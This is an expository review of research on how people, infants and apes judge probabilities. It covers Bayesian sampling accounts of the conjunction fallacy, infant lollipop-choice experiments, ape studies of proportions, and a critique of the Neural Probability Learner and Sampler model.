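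This is an impressive range for one model, but the researchers mostly compared the direction of effects and did not fit all the measures in detail. They also used different stopping rules, with a fixed number of samples for probability judgements and a margin for choices.

A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes people reuse samples from a choice when they make an estimate. If people reused their samples for the Linda question, the fallacy would disappear, because no imagined Linda can be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. Yet people commit the fallacy more often when they compare the statements directly than when they estimate the probability of each. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and draw more samples when they have to estimate a probability. Nobody has shown that this explains such a large difference.

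### Heuristics, wording and quantum probability

Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result by representativeness: people judge how well a description matches a stereotype, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. This is still a natural explanation for Linda, but the fallacy also occurs when there is no stereotype to match, as in bets on future events and questions about imaginary aliens. It even occurs when the two statements concern different people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist.

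Availability, their other well-known heuristic, is easier to combine with sampling. People estimated that four pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily, so a sample from memory would contain too many of them.

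People may also understand the question differently. Next to "feminist bank teller", the plain "bank teller" may seem to mean one who isn't a feminist. When researchers listed "bank teller who isn't a feminist" as a separate option or asked people to bet, the fallacy rate fell to between 10% and 50%. It fell to between 20% and 40% when they asked how many of a group of similar women fit each description. Wording therefore accounts for only part of the Linda effect. In the Irish weather experiment, asking about frequencies made little difference.

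A third group of researchers borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In their models, answering one question can change the state of mind in which a person answers the next. This explains why the order of questions matters, which the basic Bayesian sampler can't. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) developed one such model, the quantum sequential sampler, in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018) ran four experiments on sums for which the quantum and noise models make different predictions, and Zhu, Sanborn and Chater judge that the noise model has matched this kind of evidence better.

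The fallacy alone isn't evidence for quantum models. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) proves that no exact Bayesian model can produce it, but also gives a trivial non-quantum model that does, by letting one decision interfere with another. The proof doesn't apply to the Bayesian sampler, because the sampler draws fresh samples and applies inconsistent priors.

Crupi and Tentori raise a harder problem for the basic Bayesian sampler. People sometimes judge C more likely than B once they know that A is true, but still judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". The true probabilities must have the same order in both comparisons, and the sampler doesn't change that order by pulling them towards one half.

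### Does the mind have to count?

Costello and Watts describe their reasoner as counting marks and dividing by the total. They suggest that this happens automatically and unconsciously, but the mind must still keep a tally or something equivalent. The Bayesian sampler also requires the number of successes and the number of samples.

Some of the other procedures need less. Someone who acts on one imagined outcome, as in Vul and colleagues' argument for small samples, has nothing to count. With β = 1, they could also state a probability by answering 2/3 if the event occurred in that outcome and 1/3 if it didn't. To make a choice in the autocorrelated model, a person only has to track a running strength of evidence, which rises with each sample on one side and falls with each on the other. Confidence also depends on the number of samples, but since more samples take more time, a person could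 judge that number from how long the decision took.

A running strength can produce a probability too. Suppose a person starts at one half and moves a fixed fraction *a* of the remaining distance towards 1 after each yes, and towards 0 after each no. After *k* samples, the average judgement is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, with

*d* = ½(1 − *a*)*ᵏ*

This is the same formula as before, but it doesn't assume that people misread memories or tallies. If *a* is 0.2, a person who draws seven samples will, on average, judge an event with a probability of 5% to have a probability of 14%. The person doesn't need to know how many samples they drew, and can stop when time runs out.

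The biases in average judgements therefore can't be used to tell whether people count their samples or keep a running strength. Changing the order of the samples could distinguish the two, because a running strength gives the latest samples the most weight, while a tally weights them all equally. People who relied on a running strength would give higher probabilities when the same mixture of yeses and noes was ordered with the yeses last.

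## How infants and apes judge proportions before they can count

The textbook way to calculate a probability is to count the favourable cases and divide by the total. Infants can do neither, and the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder concluded that children don't reason about probability until about the age of seven. Since 2007, however, several groups have reported that infants aged one year or younger form expectations and even make choices based on proportions. In *Probability Without Counting and Dividing*, Shultz and Nobandegani (2020) call this "a deep and largely unnoticed puzzle" and propose a neural network that learns proportions without counting.

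How puzzling this is depends on what infants can really do. Some of the results have simpler explanations, and an attempt to repeat the most important experiment failed.

### Expectations about random draws

Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia used this tendency in 2008 to test eight-month-olds, in an experiment described in MindBlog's *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics* (2008). An experimenter shook a closed box, shut her eyes and took out five ping-pong balls, either four red and one white or the reverse. She then opened the front of the box. For some infants the box always held mostly red balls, and for others mostly white. The infants looked for 9.9 seconds on average when the five balls were an unlikely sample from that box, and 7.5 seconds when they were a likely one.

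This was an easy test. Kayhan, Gredeback and Lindskog (2017) give 70 red balls and 5 white ones as typical contents of the box. Five balls drawn from such a box will be four red and one white about 27% of the time, and one red and four white about one time in 49,000. An infant could also pass without any idea of chance, by noticing that the colours of the sample and the box didn't match.

But infants don't expect a match if the experimenter can see into the box and wants a particular colour, or if some of the objects can't physically come out, as Eckert, Call and colleagues (2018) recount in *Intuitive statistical inferences in chimpanzees and humans follow Weber's law*. Infants also seem to lack this ability at first. Denison, Reed and Xu (2012) used boxes with four balls of one colour for every one of another, and found that six-month-olds looked longer at the improbable sample but infants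 of four and a half months did not.

Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, tested infants' expectations about a single draw. Twelve-month-olds watched a film of four objects bouncing around a container with an opening at the bottom. Three were identical and one had a different colour and shape. After 13 seconds a screen hid the container and one object came out. The infants looked for 12.55 seconds if it was the odd one and 9.34 seconds if it was one of the three. They had never seen anything leave this mixture, so they couldn't have relied on remembered outcomes.

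The odd object might simply have been more interesting to the infants. To check this, the researchers showed another group a version with a barrier that trapped the three identical objects. These infants looked longer when one of the three came out than when the odd one did (14.31 seconds against 12.06). Each group had 20 infants, but the version without the barrier excluded half of those who took part, 20 others, 12 of them for fussing.

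In a 2011 follow-up, Téglás and another team varied the positions of the objects. According to Eckert and colleagues, infants considered both how many objects there were of each kind and how close each one was to the opening. Their expectations also changed appropriately with time. Just after the screen comes down, only a nearby object can have reached the opening, but later any of them might have, so the numbers matter more.

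The ability seems to have limits. In Téglás, Ibanez-Lillo and colleagues' *Numerical representations and intuitions of probabilities at 12 months* (2014), infants looked longer at the rarer kind of object when the mixture was 3 to 1 but not when it was 12 to 4. Both mixtures have the same proportion, so the infants may have been tracking individual objects, which they can do for only three or four at a time. Kayhan and colleagues, however, found that infants' looking depended on how much two larger samples differed in likelihood.

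Looking time is a rather unreliable measure. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* (2016), total looking time didn't depend on likelihood, although the infants scanned likely and unlikely outcomes differently. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024), the usual longer looks at improbable draws disappeared in one of the trial orders.

### Choosing between two jars

In most of these experiments the more probable kind of object was also the more numerous, so infants could have been comparing amounts. In 2014 Stephanie Denison and Xu published four experiments with 10- to 12-month-olds that separated probability from number. They showed each infant a pink and a black lollipop and noted which the infant approached, usually the pink one. Next they showed the infant two transparent jars containing different mixtures of lollipops. The experimenter covered the jars, drew one lollipop from each without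 looking, and hid each lollipop in a separate cup with only the stick showing. The infant could then go to one cup.

| Better jar (preferred : other) | Worse jar | Chance of a preferred lollipop | Infants who chose the better cup | Probability matching | One imagined draw from each jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:4 | 12:36 | 75% or 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 16:4 | 24:96 | 80% or 20% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
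| 8:14 | 8:72 | 36% or 10% | 75% | 78% | 63% |
| 60:15 | 60:40 | 80% or 60% | 71% | 57% | 60% |

*Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy, 2020) reports that 24 infants took part in the 12:4 experiment. The other percentages match 19, 18 and 17 infants out of 24, so those experiments were probably the same size. If so, the highest and lowest results, 79% and 71%, differ by only two infants, and 17 out of 24 isn't quite significantly better than guessing (*p* = 0.06). The four experiments combined would have 72 correct choices out of 96, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

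Shultz and Nobandegani interpret the results as probability matching, meaning that infants choose each cup in proportion to its chance of holding the preferred lollipop. In the 60:15 experiment, infants would then choose the better cup with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. But each infant chose only once, and an average of single choices can't show how any one infant decides. Suppose half the infants know which cup is better and always choose it, while the rest guess because they have lost track of the cups or don't care which lollipop they get. Then 75% will choose the better cup in every experiment, which fits the data at least as well as matching does.

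Giving each infant repeated choices would help, because half of these infants would be right every time, whereas a matcher in the 12:4 experiment would be right three times out of four. But an infant who always knows the better cup and goes to the wrong one a quarter of the time would still look like a matcher in that experiment. Researchers would also have to vary the proportions to tell those two apart. The 60:15 experiment is the most useful for this, but it would need about 55 infants to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 75% from the 57% that matching predicts.

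Infants might also be sampling. Someone could imagine one draw from each jar, choose the cup with the preferred lollipop, and guess if both imagined draws or neither gave one. If the chances of a preferred lollipop are *p*₁ for the better jar and *p*₂ for the worse, the chance of choosing the better cup is

½ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2

The predictions in the last column of the table are all within the margin of error for 24 infants. Three imagined draws from each jar would give 90% in the 12:4 experiment and 94% in the 16:4 experiment, both too high. So if infants sample, they either take very few samples or make other mistakes as well.

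### Rules that don't need proportions

Choosing the jar with more preferred lollipops wouldn't have worked, since both jars had the same number of them in three of the experiments, and the jar with more was the wrong choice in the fourth. Choosing a jar in which the preferred colour was the more common one would have worked in the 12:4 and 16:4 experiments, but not in the other two, where the jars didn't differ in this respect.

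However, avoiding the jar with more unwanted lollipops gives the right answer in all four experiments (4 against 36, 4 against 96, 14 against 72 and 15 against 40). Shultz and Nobandegani write that the 8:14 experiment rules this strategy out, but the numbers they give don't, unless the original design had a further feature they leave out.

Placì and colleagues also point out that the lollipops were stacked in narrow jars, so the unwanted ones may have hidden many of the 24 preferred lollipops in the worse jar of the 16:4 experiment. If an infant could see about 20 lollipops in each jar, about 16 would be the preferred colour in the better jar and about 4 in the worse one. The infant could then choose the better jar just by comparing how many preferred lollipops were visible.

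*Do infants compare ratios or use simpler heuristics in probabilistic inference?* (Gualtieri, Bonawitz and Denison, 2015) found that infants chose a 4:1 jar over a 1.5:1 jar, as in the 60:15 experiment, but were at chance when the ratios were reversed to 1:4 and 1:1.5. Accounts based on proportions alone have trouble explaining this difference. The chances of drawing a preferred object differ by 20 percentage points in both cases, so choosing by one imagined draw from each jar would succeed 60% of the time in both. Probability matching predicts more success with the reversed ratios (67%) than with the original ratios (57%). Infants may lose interest when most of the objects they see are unwanted, or the difference may be due to chance.

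### A failed replication

Placì and colleagues repeated the choice experiment with wide boxes that let children see all the contents. They also had parents wear opaque glasses, because parents in the lollipop experiments could see the jars while holding their children and might have unintentionally nudged them towards the better cup. The preferred objects were blue plastic eggs with cartoon eyes and a finger puppet inside, and the others were empty white eggs.

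| Blue eggs : white eggs | Infants who chose the better cup | 3- and 4-year-olds who did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:3 against 16:48 | 17 of 34 (50%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| 48:0 against 0:48 | 18 of 31 (58%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |

The infants also failed with boxes of a single colour, where they didn't need to judge proportions, so the study can't show that they lack that ability. They may not have wanted the blue eggs much. When they first chose between one blue and one white egg, 28 of 62 didn't choose the blue one. The researchers excluded those infants, but many of the rest could have chosen blue by accident. The lollipop experiments also relied on one preference trial, so they had the same weakness. The difference between 50% in this study and 75% in the original is only borderline significant (*p* of about 0.06).

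The older children's failure is more troubling, because it would be strange if children could compare proportions at one but not at three. The older children did better than chance when each box had one colour, so most of them understood the task, but they showed no sign of using proportions. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues had found the same in 2016 in three similar experiments. In one, a machine made the draws, and 90% of the children succeeded when the outcome was certain, but they were at chance when they had to compare proportions.

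Téglás and colleagues' 2007 study suggests young children may have expectations they can't use in a deliberate decision. Three-year-olds watched a ball in a box with one hole on one side and three on the other, and pressed a button when the ball came out. They pressed faster when it came out on the three-hole side (1,186 milliseconds against 1,332). But when the researchers asked where the ball would come out, only five-year-olds favoured the likelier side. This might explain why preschoolers fail at choosing, but it doesn't explain why infants succeed.

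### Apes and monkeys

Each ape can make many choices, so the evidence from apes depends less on single decisions. Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues (2013), in *Apes are intuitive statisticians*, offered 28 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans a choice between two hidden pieces of food. One came from a bucket with four banana pellets to every piece of carrot, and the other from a bucket with the opposite mixture. The apes, who preferred banana, chose the piece from the bucket with more banana in 71% of trials. Twenty of the 28 did so on the first trial, before they could have learned from the results. The apes still chose it in 64% of trials when the experimenter could neither see nor feel what she was offering.

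The apes also chose a bucket of 20 banana pellets 80% of the time over one with 100 pellets and 200 pieces of carrot, so they weren't just choosing the bucket with the most banana. They might have been following a rule of avoiding carrot, though. Eckert and colleagues accept that the earlier work didn't rule this out, and note that capuchin monkeys failed when they couldn't use the equivalent rule.

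Eckert and colleagues therefore tested 24 chimpanzees in a sanctuary with peanuts and carrots, and included a check for carrot avoidance. They varied how different the two mixtures were, which they measured with a "ratio of ratios". For buckets with 4:1 and 1:4, this is 4 divided by ¼, or 16. If the mixtures are the same, it is 1. Accuracy depended on the logarithm of this number, both for the chimpanzees and for 144 human adults who did a computer version.

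This is a form of Weber's law, under which how well we can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their absolute difference. Anyone who can tell 10 objects from 20 at a glance can also tell 500 from 1,000. Denison and Xu's results rise as the law predicts, from 71% at a ratio of ratios of 2.7 to 79% at 16, but they differ by only one or two infants, which is no evidence for the law.

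Apes have more trouble with other versions of the problem. Eckert, Rakoczy and Call (2017), in *Are great apes able to reason from multi-item samples*, had apes infer the contents of a covered container from a sample. The apes tended to prefer a container that had produced four preferred items and eight others to one that had produced two preferred items and one other. The two ratios differed only by a factor of 4, which may have been too small a difference for them. Eckert, Rakoczy and colleagues (2021), in *The Ape Lottery*, found that chimpanzees, unlike the infants in Téglás's 2011 study, ignored where objects were when predicting which would come out.

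The evidence for monkeys is weaker. In Placì, Eckert and colleagues' *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* (2018), only one of 11 animals succeeded in every condition. In *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?* (2026), Beaud, Detourbet and colleagues tested ten monkeys with jars of peanuts and kidney beans and analysed each monkey's results separately. A few seemed to use proportions, but most relied on the number of peanuts or on other simple rules. A group may therefore score above chance even if few of its animals judge proportions. Studies that record only one choice per infant can't rule out the same mixture of strategies among infants.

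### How a proportion might be judged without counting

The best-supported explanation is that infants and apes combine rough estimates of amounts. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) found that six-month-olds could tell 8 objects from 16 but not 8 from 12. Psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system, which estimates the number of objects without counting them.

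A simple model shows how far such a system could go. Suppose the mind represents each amount on a logarithmic scale, with a random error of standard deviation *w*. On that scale, subtracting one amount from another gives their ratio, so no division is necessary. Comparing two jars involves four amounts and four errors, and the chance of choosing the better jar is

Φ(ln *R* / 2*w*)

Here *R* is the ratio of ratios, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its centre. Comparing two plain numbers involves only two errors, so the divisor is √2 × *w*. An infant who can just tell 2 from 1 should therefore just be able to detect a ratio of ratios of 2 to the power √2, or about 2.7. By ten months, infants can tell 3 from 2, which lowers the minimum to about 1.8. The ratios of ratios for Denison and Xu's jars were all well above this minimum.

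The model predicts better choices than infants make. If infants are right three times out of four when comparing 3 with 2, they should choose the better cup 88% of the time in the 60:15 experiment and over 99% in the 12:4 experiment. If half of them guess for unrelated reasons, the predictions for the four experiments, in the table's order, become 75%, 75%, 74% and 69%, very close to the actual results. But the model can't explain why infants fail with 12:4 after succeeding with 3:1, or why they fail when the ratios are reversed.

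Infants may also see proportions directly, without estimating the amounts first, since a jar with a higher proportion of pink lollipops looks pinker. Weber's law applies to many kinds of perception, so finding it in chimpanzees doesn't show whether they estimate numbers or the overall look of a mixture. Beaud and colleagues describe an experiment in which two rhesus macaques learned to choose the picture with the higher ratio of good symbols to bad ones, and both the numbers and the areas of the symbols affected their choices. Shultz and Nobandegani point to experiments in which infants could use number when area was no help, but infants may still use area when it is informative, as it is with lollipops of equal size. Making the preferred lollipops smaller than the others would help test whether infants rely on number or area.

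Simulation could explain the 2011 results, where time and distance mattered as well as the mixture. Simulating a draw from a jar of lollipops is also simple. If an infant's attention falls on one lollipop at random, that lollipop is a sample, and the infant gets it without counting or estimating. Liu and Su (2026), in *Understanding the Uncertainties*, propose that judging quantities and reasoning about possibilities both contribute to children's sense of probability, so infants may not rely on a single method.

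These explanations make different predictions. With jars of 240:60 against 60:240, the ratio in the better jar is 16 times the ratio in the worse one. The same is true of 128:160 against 8:160, so the number model predicts equal success on both pairs. If the choice instead depends on one random glance at each jar, the success rate should be 80% for the first pair and 70% for the second. Beaud and colleagues gave their macaques both pairs, but most of those animals weren't using proportions. With infants, researchers could also track eye movements. If infants judge from a few glances, those who happen to look at more pink lollipops in the worse jar should choose its cup more often.

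## A neural network that learns probabilities without counting

A learner can learn a proportion by repeatedly correcting its own errors. Shultz and Nobandegani built their model of infants, the Neural Probability Learner and Sampler (NPLS), on this idea. A neural network learns how likely each jar is to yield a preferred object, and a sampling procedure then uses the trained network to choose a jar. The network's learning rests on simple mathematics and is much easier to defend than the sampling procedure.

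### Learning a proportion from errors

Take a jar with three preferred objects and one other. A learner starts with an estimate *p* of 0.5, looks at one object at a time, and scores it 1 if it is the preferred kind and 0 if it isn't. After each look, the estimate moves a small fraction *a* of the way towards the score:

new *p* = *p* + *a* × (outcome − *p*)

With *a* = 0.1, the three preferred objects raise the estimate to 0.55, 0.595 and 0.636, and the other object lowers it to 0.572. After about ten passes through the jar, the estimate settles into a cycle between 0.71 and 0.79 that averages exactly 0.75. The average change per object shows why:

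¾ × *a*(1 − *p*) + ¼ × *a*(0 − *p*) = *a*(¾ − *p*)

This is positive when the estimate is below ¾ and negative when it is above. The running strength described earlier, which adults may use instead of tallying samples, follows the same rule.

Neural networks generally learn by reducing the sum of their squared errors, which leads to the same place. Suppose a jar holds *N*₁ preferred objects and *N*₀ others, and the network gives the same output *x* for every object in it. The total error is

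*E* = *N*₁(1 − *x*)² + *N*₀*x*²

The error is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2*N*₁(1 − *x*) + 2*N*₀*x* = 0, so *x* = *N*₁/(*N*₁ + *N*₀)

The best output is therefore the proportion of preferred objects. Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, had already proved more generally that the output converges on the true probability as the number of examples grows. The proof holds for any learner that minimises squared error, whatever kind of network it uses.

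The learner keeps no total and never divides one number by another. Each example raises or lowers its estimate. Preferred objects appear three times as often as the other kind, so they raise the estimate three times as often as the other kind lowers it. At an estimate of ¾, each increase is a third as large as each decrease, so the two balance. This requires the learner to look at all the objects about equally often. An infant who kept looking back at the pink lollipops would overestimate their share.

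A learner that doesn't count also has to trade speed against precision. If the objects come in random order and *a* is 0.1, the average estimate is within 1 percentage point of the right answer after 31 objects, but estimates keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *a* = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 3 points, but the average estimate takes about 320 objects to get as close. A learner could avoid the trade-off by moving 1/*k* of the way at the *k*th object, which gives the exact proportion, but it would have to count the objects to know *k*.

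### How NPLS builds its network

NPLS uses a learning algorithm called sibling-descendant cascade-correlation, which adds units to a network during training. For the jars with 12 preferred lollipops and 4 others, and 12 preferred and 36 others, it works like this:

1. Each lollipop becomes one training example. The input is 1 or 2, for the jar, and the target output is 1 for a preferred lollipop and 0 for any other. The first jar supplies 12 examples with target 1 and 4 with target 0.
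2. The network starts with an input unit connected directly to an output unit, which can only give values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the squared error.
3. When the error stops falling, the algorithm trains several candidate units and adds the one whose activity varies most closely with the remaining error. It freezes the weights leading into this new "hidden" unit and returns to step 2.
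4. When several rounds of steps 2 and 3 in a row bring hardly any improvement, training ends.

The last step is necessary because the error can never reach zero. Even with the ideal output of 0.75 for the first jar, the error is 12 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.75² = 3. Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would keep adding units forever to predict which lollipop comes next.

The hidden units aren't necessary for this task. The output unit applies an S-shaped function to a constant plus a weight times the jar's number. A constant of 3.30 and a weight of −2.20 give 0.75 for jar 1 and 0.25 for jar 2. Shultz and Nobandegani acknowledge that two weights may be enough, and found that networks without hidden units came close to the ideal values. They prefer the growing network, which added two hidden units on average, because it can also learn more complicated distributions. The infant experiments therefore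 support learning from errors but are not evidence that the infant brain recruits new units to learn a proportion.

The model also treats each object an infant sees in a jar as if it had been drawn. That is reasonable when the experimenter draws blindly from a well-mixed jar, but NPLS doesn't explain how infants know that other draws, such as those by an experimenter who can see inside, needn't match the contents. In *Infant Statisticians* (2019), Denison and Xu, who ran the lollipop experiments, argue that infants' reasoning about uncertainty is based on inferences from populations to samples, a step that NPLS assumes.

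### From probabilities to choices

Once the network has learned, the simplest way to use it would be to pick the jar with the higher output. That jar would be the better one every time, whereas infants chose it about three-quarters of the time. NPLS instead starts from the desired result, a preferred object with a target of 1, and samples a jar that could have produced it. The chance of choosing a jar is proportional to

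exp(−β × (1 − output)²)

so jars with outputs closer to 1 are more likely choices. The parameter β sets how strongly the choice favours them.

For outputs of 0.75 and 0.25, the squared distances from 1 are 0.0625 and 0.5625. They differ by 0.5, so the chance of choosing the better jar is

1/(1 + exp(−β/2))

If β is 0, this is 50%, and it approaches 100% as β grows. It equals 75% when β is 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2. The model's agreement with the infants in this experiment therefore depends on β as well as on what the network has learned. With the same β, the formula gives 57% for the fourth experiment, where 71% of infants chose the better cup. A β of about 7.5 would match that result but make the other predictions inaccurate.

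| Jars (preferred : other) | Ideal outputs | Infants who chose the better cup | Formula with β = 2.2 | Formula with β = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:4 against 12:36 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 98% |
| 16:4 against 24:96 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 79% | 79% | 99% |
| 8:14 against 8:72 | 0.36 and 0.10 | 75% | 71% | 95% |
| 60:15 against 60:40 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 71% | 57% | 71% |

With only about 24 infants, the gap in the last row may be due to chance. But the paper gives no value for β and no reason why infants should have one near 2.2. The formula comes from Nobandegani and Shultz (2017), *Converting Cascade-Correlation Neural Nets into Probabilistic Generative Models*, which used it to make a network that sorts examples into categories produce new examples of a category. They used β = 10 in one task and 20 in another, and showed that β = 1 let too many bad examples through. At β = 10, infants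 would choose the better of the first two jars 99% of the time.

The formula also differs from Bayes' rule, the standard way to reason from a result back to its source. If both jars are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the better jar a chance of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25), or exactly 75%, without any β. An infant could produce these odds without a network by thinking of a jar at random and imagining one draw from it. If the draw is the preferred colour, the infant chooses that jar; otherwise, the infant starts again with a new random jar.

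Kharratzadeh and Shultz had used a different sampler, a unit that fires whenever the learned probability plus random noise exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, an output of 0.75 makes the unit fire 76% of the time. (The paper's example sets the threshold at 1, which would give 24%.) This sampler simulates whether a given jar will yield a preferred object, while NPLS simulates which jar a preferred object came from.

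### How well the simulations fit the infants

Shultz and Nobandegani trained 20 networks for each of the four lollipop experiments and drew 1,000 samples from each network. The 1,000 samples serve only to measure how often each network picks each jar, and simulating an infant who chooses once takes one sample. The networks' outputs closely matched the true proportions, and the sampled choices correlated with the infants' choices at 0.958 across eight conditions. They later extended the work to 24 simulations of infant experiments, with two further proofs.

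The correlation is much less impressive than it looks. The eight conditions are the better and the worse cup in each of four experiments, so the two shares in each experiment always add up to 100%. Including both makes the correlation high for any model that favours the better cup. A model that predicted 60% for the better cup in every experiment, regardless of the jars, would have a correlation of 0.994, higher than that of NPLS.

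With only the four better cups, the formula with β = 2.2 still correlates with the infants' choices at about 0.94, but four points are too few for this to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). The correlation also doesn't reflect the difference in scale between the formula's predictions, which range over 22 percentage points, and the infants' results, which range over 8.

Other experiments fit less well. The formula with β = 2.2 predicts 57% for jars of 4:1 against 1.5:1 and 65% for the reversed ratios, but infants succeeded only with the original jars. The network's ideal output is also the same for 3:1 and 12:4 mixtures, but infants showed expectations only for the first.

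The formula also predicts 75% success with Placì and colleagues' boxes of plastic eggs. The infants' failure there is weak evidence against the model, because they also failed the single-colour control. The preschoolers' results are harder to reconcile with it. Of the 24 who chose correctly with single colours, only 14 did so when they had to compare proportions. In the model, one-year-olds learn proportions almost perfectly, so it doesn't explain by itself why children two or three years older can't use them.

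### How much looking the network needs

Infants in the lollipop experiments saw the jars briefly, while neural networks usually learn by going through the same examples many times. Kharratzadeh and Shultz's network took about 400 passes to learn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. For a jar of 100 lollipops, 400 passes would mean 40,000 glances, or nearly four hours at three glances a second. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, the network needed only about 70 more passes because it already had enough hidden units.

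A pass through the examples needn't correspond to a fixed amount of looking, since a brain might go over what it has seen again or learn more from each glance. Nobandegani and Shultz (2023), in *Neural Network Modeling of Pure Reasoning in Preverbal Infants*, consider their networks' speed an advantage of the model. But computing speed differs from the amount of experience required. A mind that needed only 31 glances would be better described by the simple rule with *a* = 0.1 than by a growing network.

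Error-driven learning is more plausible when infants see events one after another. In *Expectancy Learning from Probabilistic Input by Infants*, infants learned to look towards the place where a target usually appeared. After it appeared in the unlikely place, they were more likely to look there on the next trial. A rule that adjusts the estimate after every outcome predicts this shift.

A learner that counts would also adjust after a surprise. *The Goldilocks Effect* models the attention of seven- and eight-month-olds with an ideal learner that counts how often each event has occurred and combines the counts with an initial belief that all events are equally likely. The two kinds of learner differ most after long experience. After a hundred events, one more hardly changes an estimate based on counts, but under the simple rule with a fixed *a*, a surprise of a given size always moves the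 estimate by the same amount. An experiment that put the same surprise early or late in a long sequence could therefore help tell them apart.

### Replies to the approximate number system

The main rival explanation to NPLS is that infants could compare the two jars by estimating amounts with the approximate number system. Shultz and Nobandegani reply that infants would have to divide one estimate by another, and that division is difficult and develops late. They add, citing Xu and Spelke, that the system is too imprecise. Infant number experiments had used at most 16 objects, while the lollipop jars held up to 96 of one colour. They also object that nobody had turned this account into a working model of infants' probabilistic reasoning.

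Most of these replies are weak. In the logarithmic model of number, comparing ratios doesn't require division, and under Weber's law large numbers are no harder than small ones. The precision that Shultz and Nobandegani see in the infants' choices is in four group averages, each based on about 24 infants who made one choice apiece, so the number system's imprecision doesn't rule it out. Shultz and Nobandegani are right that a working model is better than a vague appeal to number sense, but the number account can also make numerical predictions once someone specifies the size of the errors in the estimates.

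They make a better argument in *Modeling the Learning and Use of Probability Distributions in Chimpanzees and Humans* (2022). Eckert and colleagues had taken the effect of the "ratio of ratios" on chimpanzees' and adults' choices as evidence for Weber's law. NPLS has no such law built in. But the two mixtures in that experiment were nearly mirror images, such as 4:1 and 1:4. For exact mirror images with a ratio of ratios *R*, the proportion in the better mixture is

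√*R*/(1 + √*R*)

This rises from 59% at *R* = 2 to 80% at *R* = 16. Each doubling of *R* adds 6 to 8 points, so the increase is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *R*. Animals that chose each option in proportion to its chance of success would therefore appear to follow Weber's law. Shultz and Nobandegani suggest repeating the experiment with mixtures for which the two accounts differ.

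Two pairs of jars would help distinguish NPLS from a number system that compares ratios: 60:30 against 30:60, and 90:10 against 90:40. In both pairs, one jar's ratio is four times the other's, so the number system should do equally well on them. With β = 2.2, NPLS predicts 68% correct for the first pair and 55% for the second.

The same research group has built a network that compares whole numbers. According to *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Robust Generalization*, training on pairs of numbers from 1 to 9 was enough to make the network faster and more accurate when the ratio between the numbers was larger. Ratio effects can therefore emerge from learning, so finding Weber's law in infants wouldn't by itself show that they are born with a number system.

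### Chimpanzees, schoolchildren and bouncing balls

To simulate different species and ages, the modellers vary the score threshold, which is how far an output may be from its target and still count as correct. The default is 0.4. With a threshold above 0.5, an output near one half counts as correct whether the target is 1 or 0, so a network can presumably finish training before it has fully learned the difference between the jars.

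| Simulated group | Score threshold |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.60 |
| Infants aged 12 months | 0.52 |
| Children aged 6, 7 and 8 | 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 |
| Children aged 10 and 12 | 0.50 and 0.49 |
| Human adults | 0.50 |

Shultz and Nobandegani chose the thresholds for chimpanzees and adults by judgement, without searching for the best fit. With the easiest mixtures, the simulated chimpanzees chose correctly about 70% of the time and the simulated adults about 80%, close to the real results. The thresholds can reproduce differences within one experiment, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of how deeply a person or animal learns. Taken literally, the thresholds used across the studies imply that one-year-olds learn more thoroughly than six-year-olds, and twelve-year-olds more thoroughly than adults.

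*A Computational Model of Children's Learning and Use of Probabilities* (Wang, Shultz and Nobandegani, 2023), a study of schoolchildren, also needed a new mechanism. In the original experiments by O'Grady and Xu, children chose between two pictured trays of marbles, hoping for a particular colour. Accuracy increased with age and with the difference between the trays' proportions of that colour. But when the proportions were similar and the worse tray contained more marbles of the right colour, children aged 8 to 12 tended to choose the worse tray.

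NPLS alone would favour the better tray. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that children sometimes compare only the numbers of marbles of the right colour, and do so less often as the proportions become easier to tell apart. The simulated eight-year-olds then chose correctly 20% of the time in the hardest comparisons and 60% in the easiest. Correlations with the children's choices were between 0.90 and 0.94, but Wang and colleagues had added the assumption to produce this pattern. They suggest that lessons about whole numbers temporarily interfere with a sense of probability. This might explain the results for schoolchildren, but three-year-olds have had few such lessons.

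Nobandegani and Shultz also simulated the 2011 study of bouncing objects, in which a screen hid three balls of one colour and one of another for 0, 1 or 2 seconds before one ball came out. The model has a number network, which gives the more numerous colour a probability of 75%, and a distance network, which gives the same probability to the ball nearest the opening. It uses the distance network's error at 0 seconds, the average of the two networks' errors at 1 second and the number network's error at 2 seconds. A larger error represents greater surprise and therefore longer looking. The correlation between errors and looking times was 0.94, the same as for an earlier model that simulated the balls' movements.

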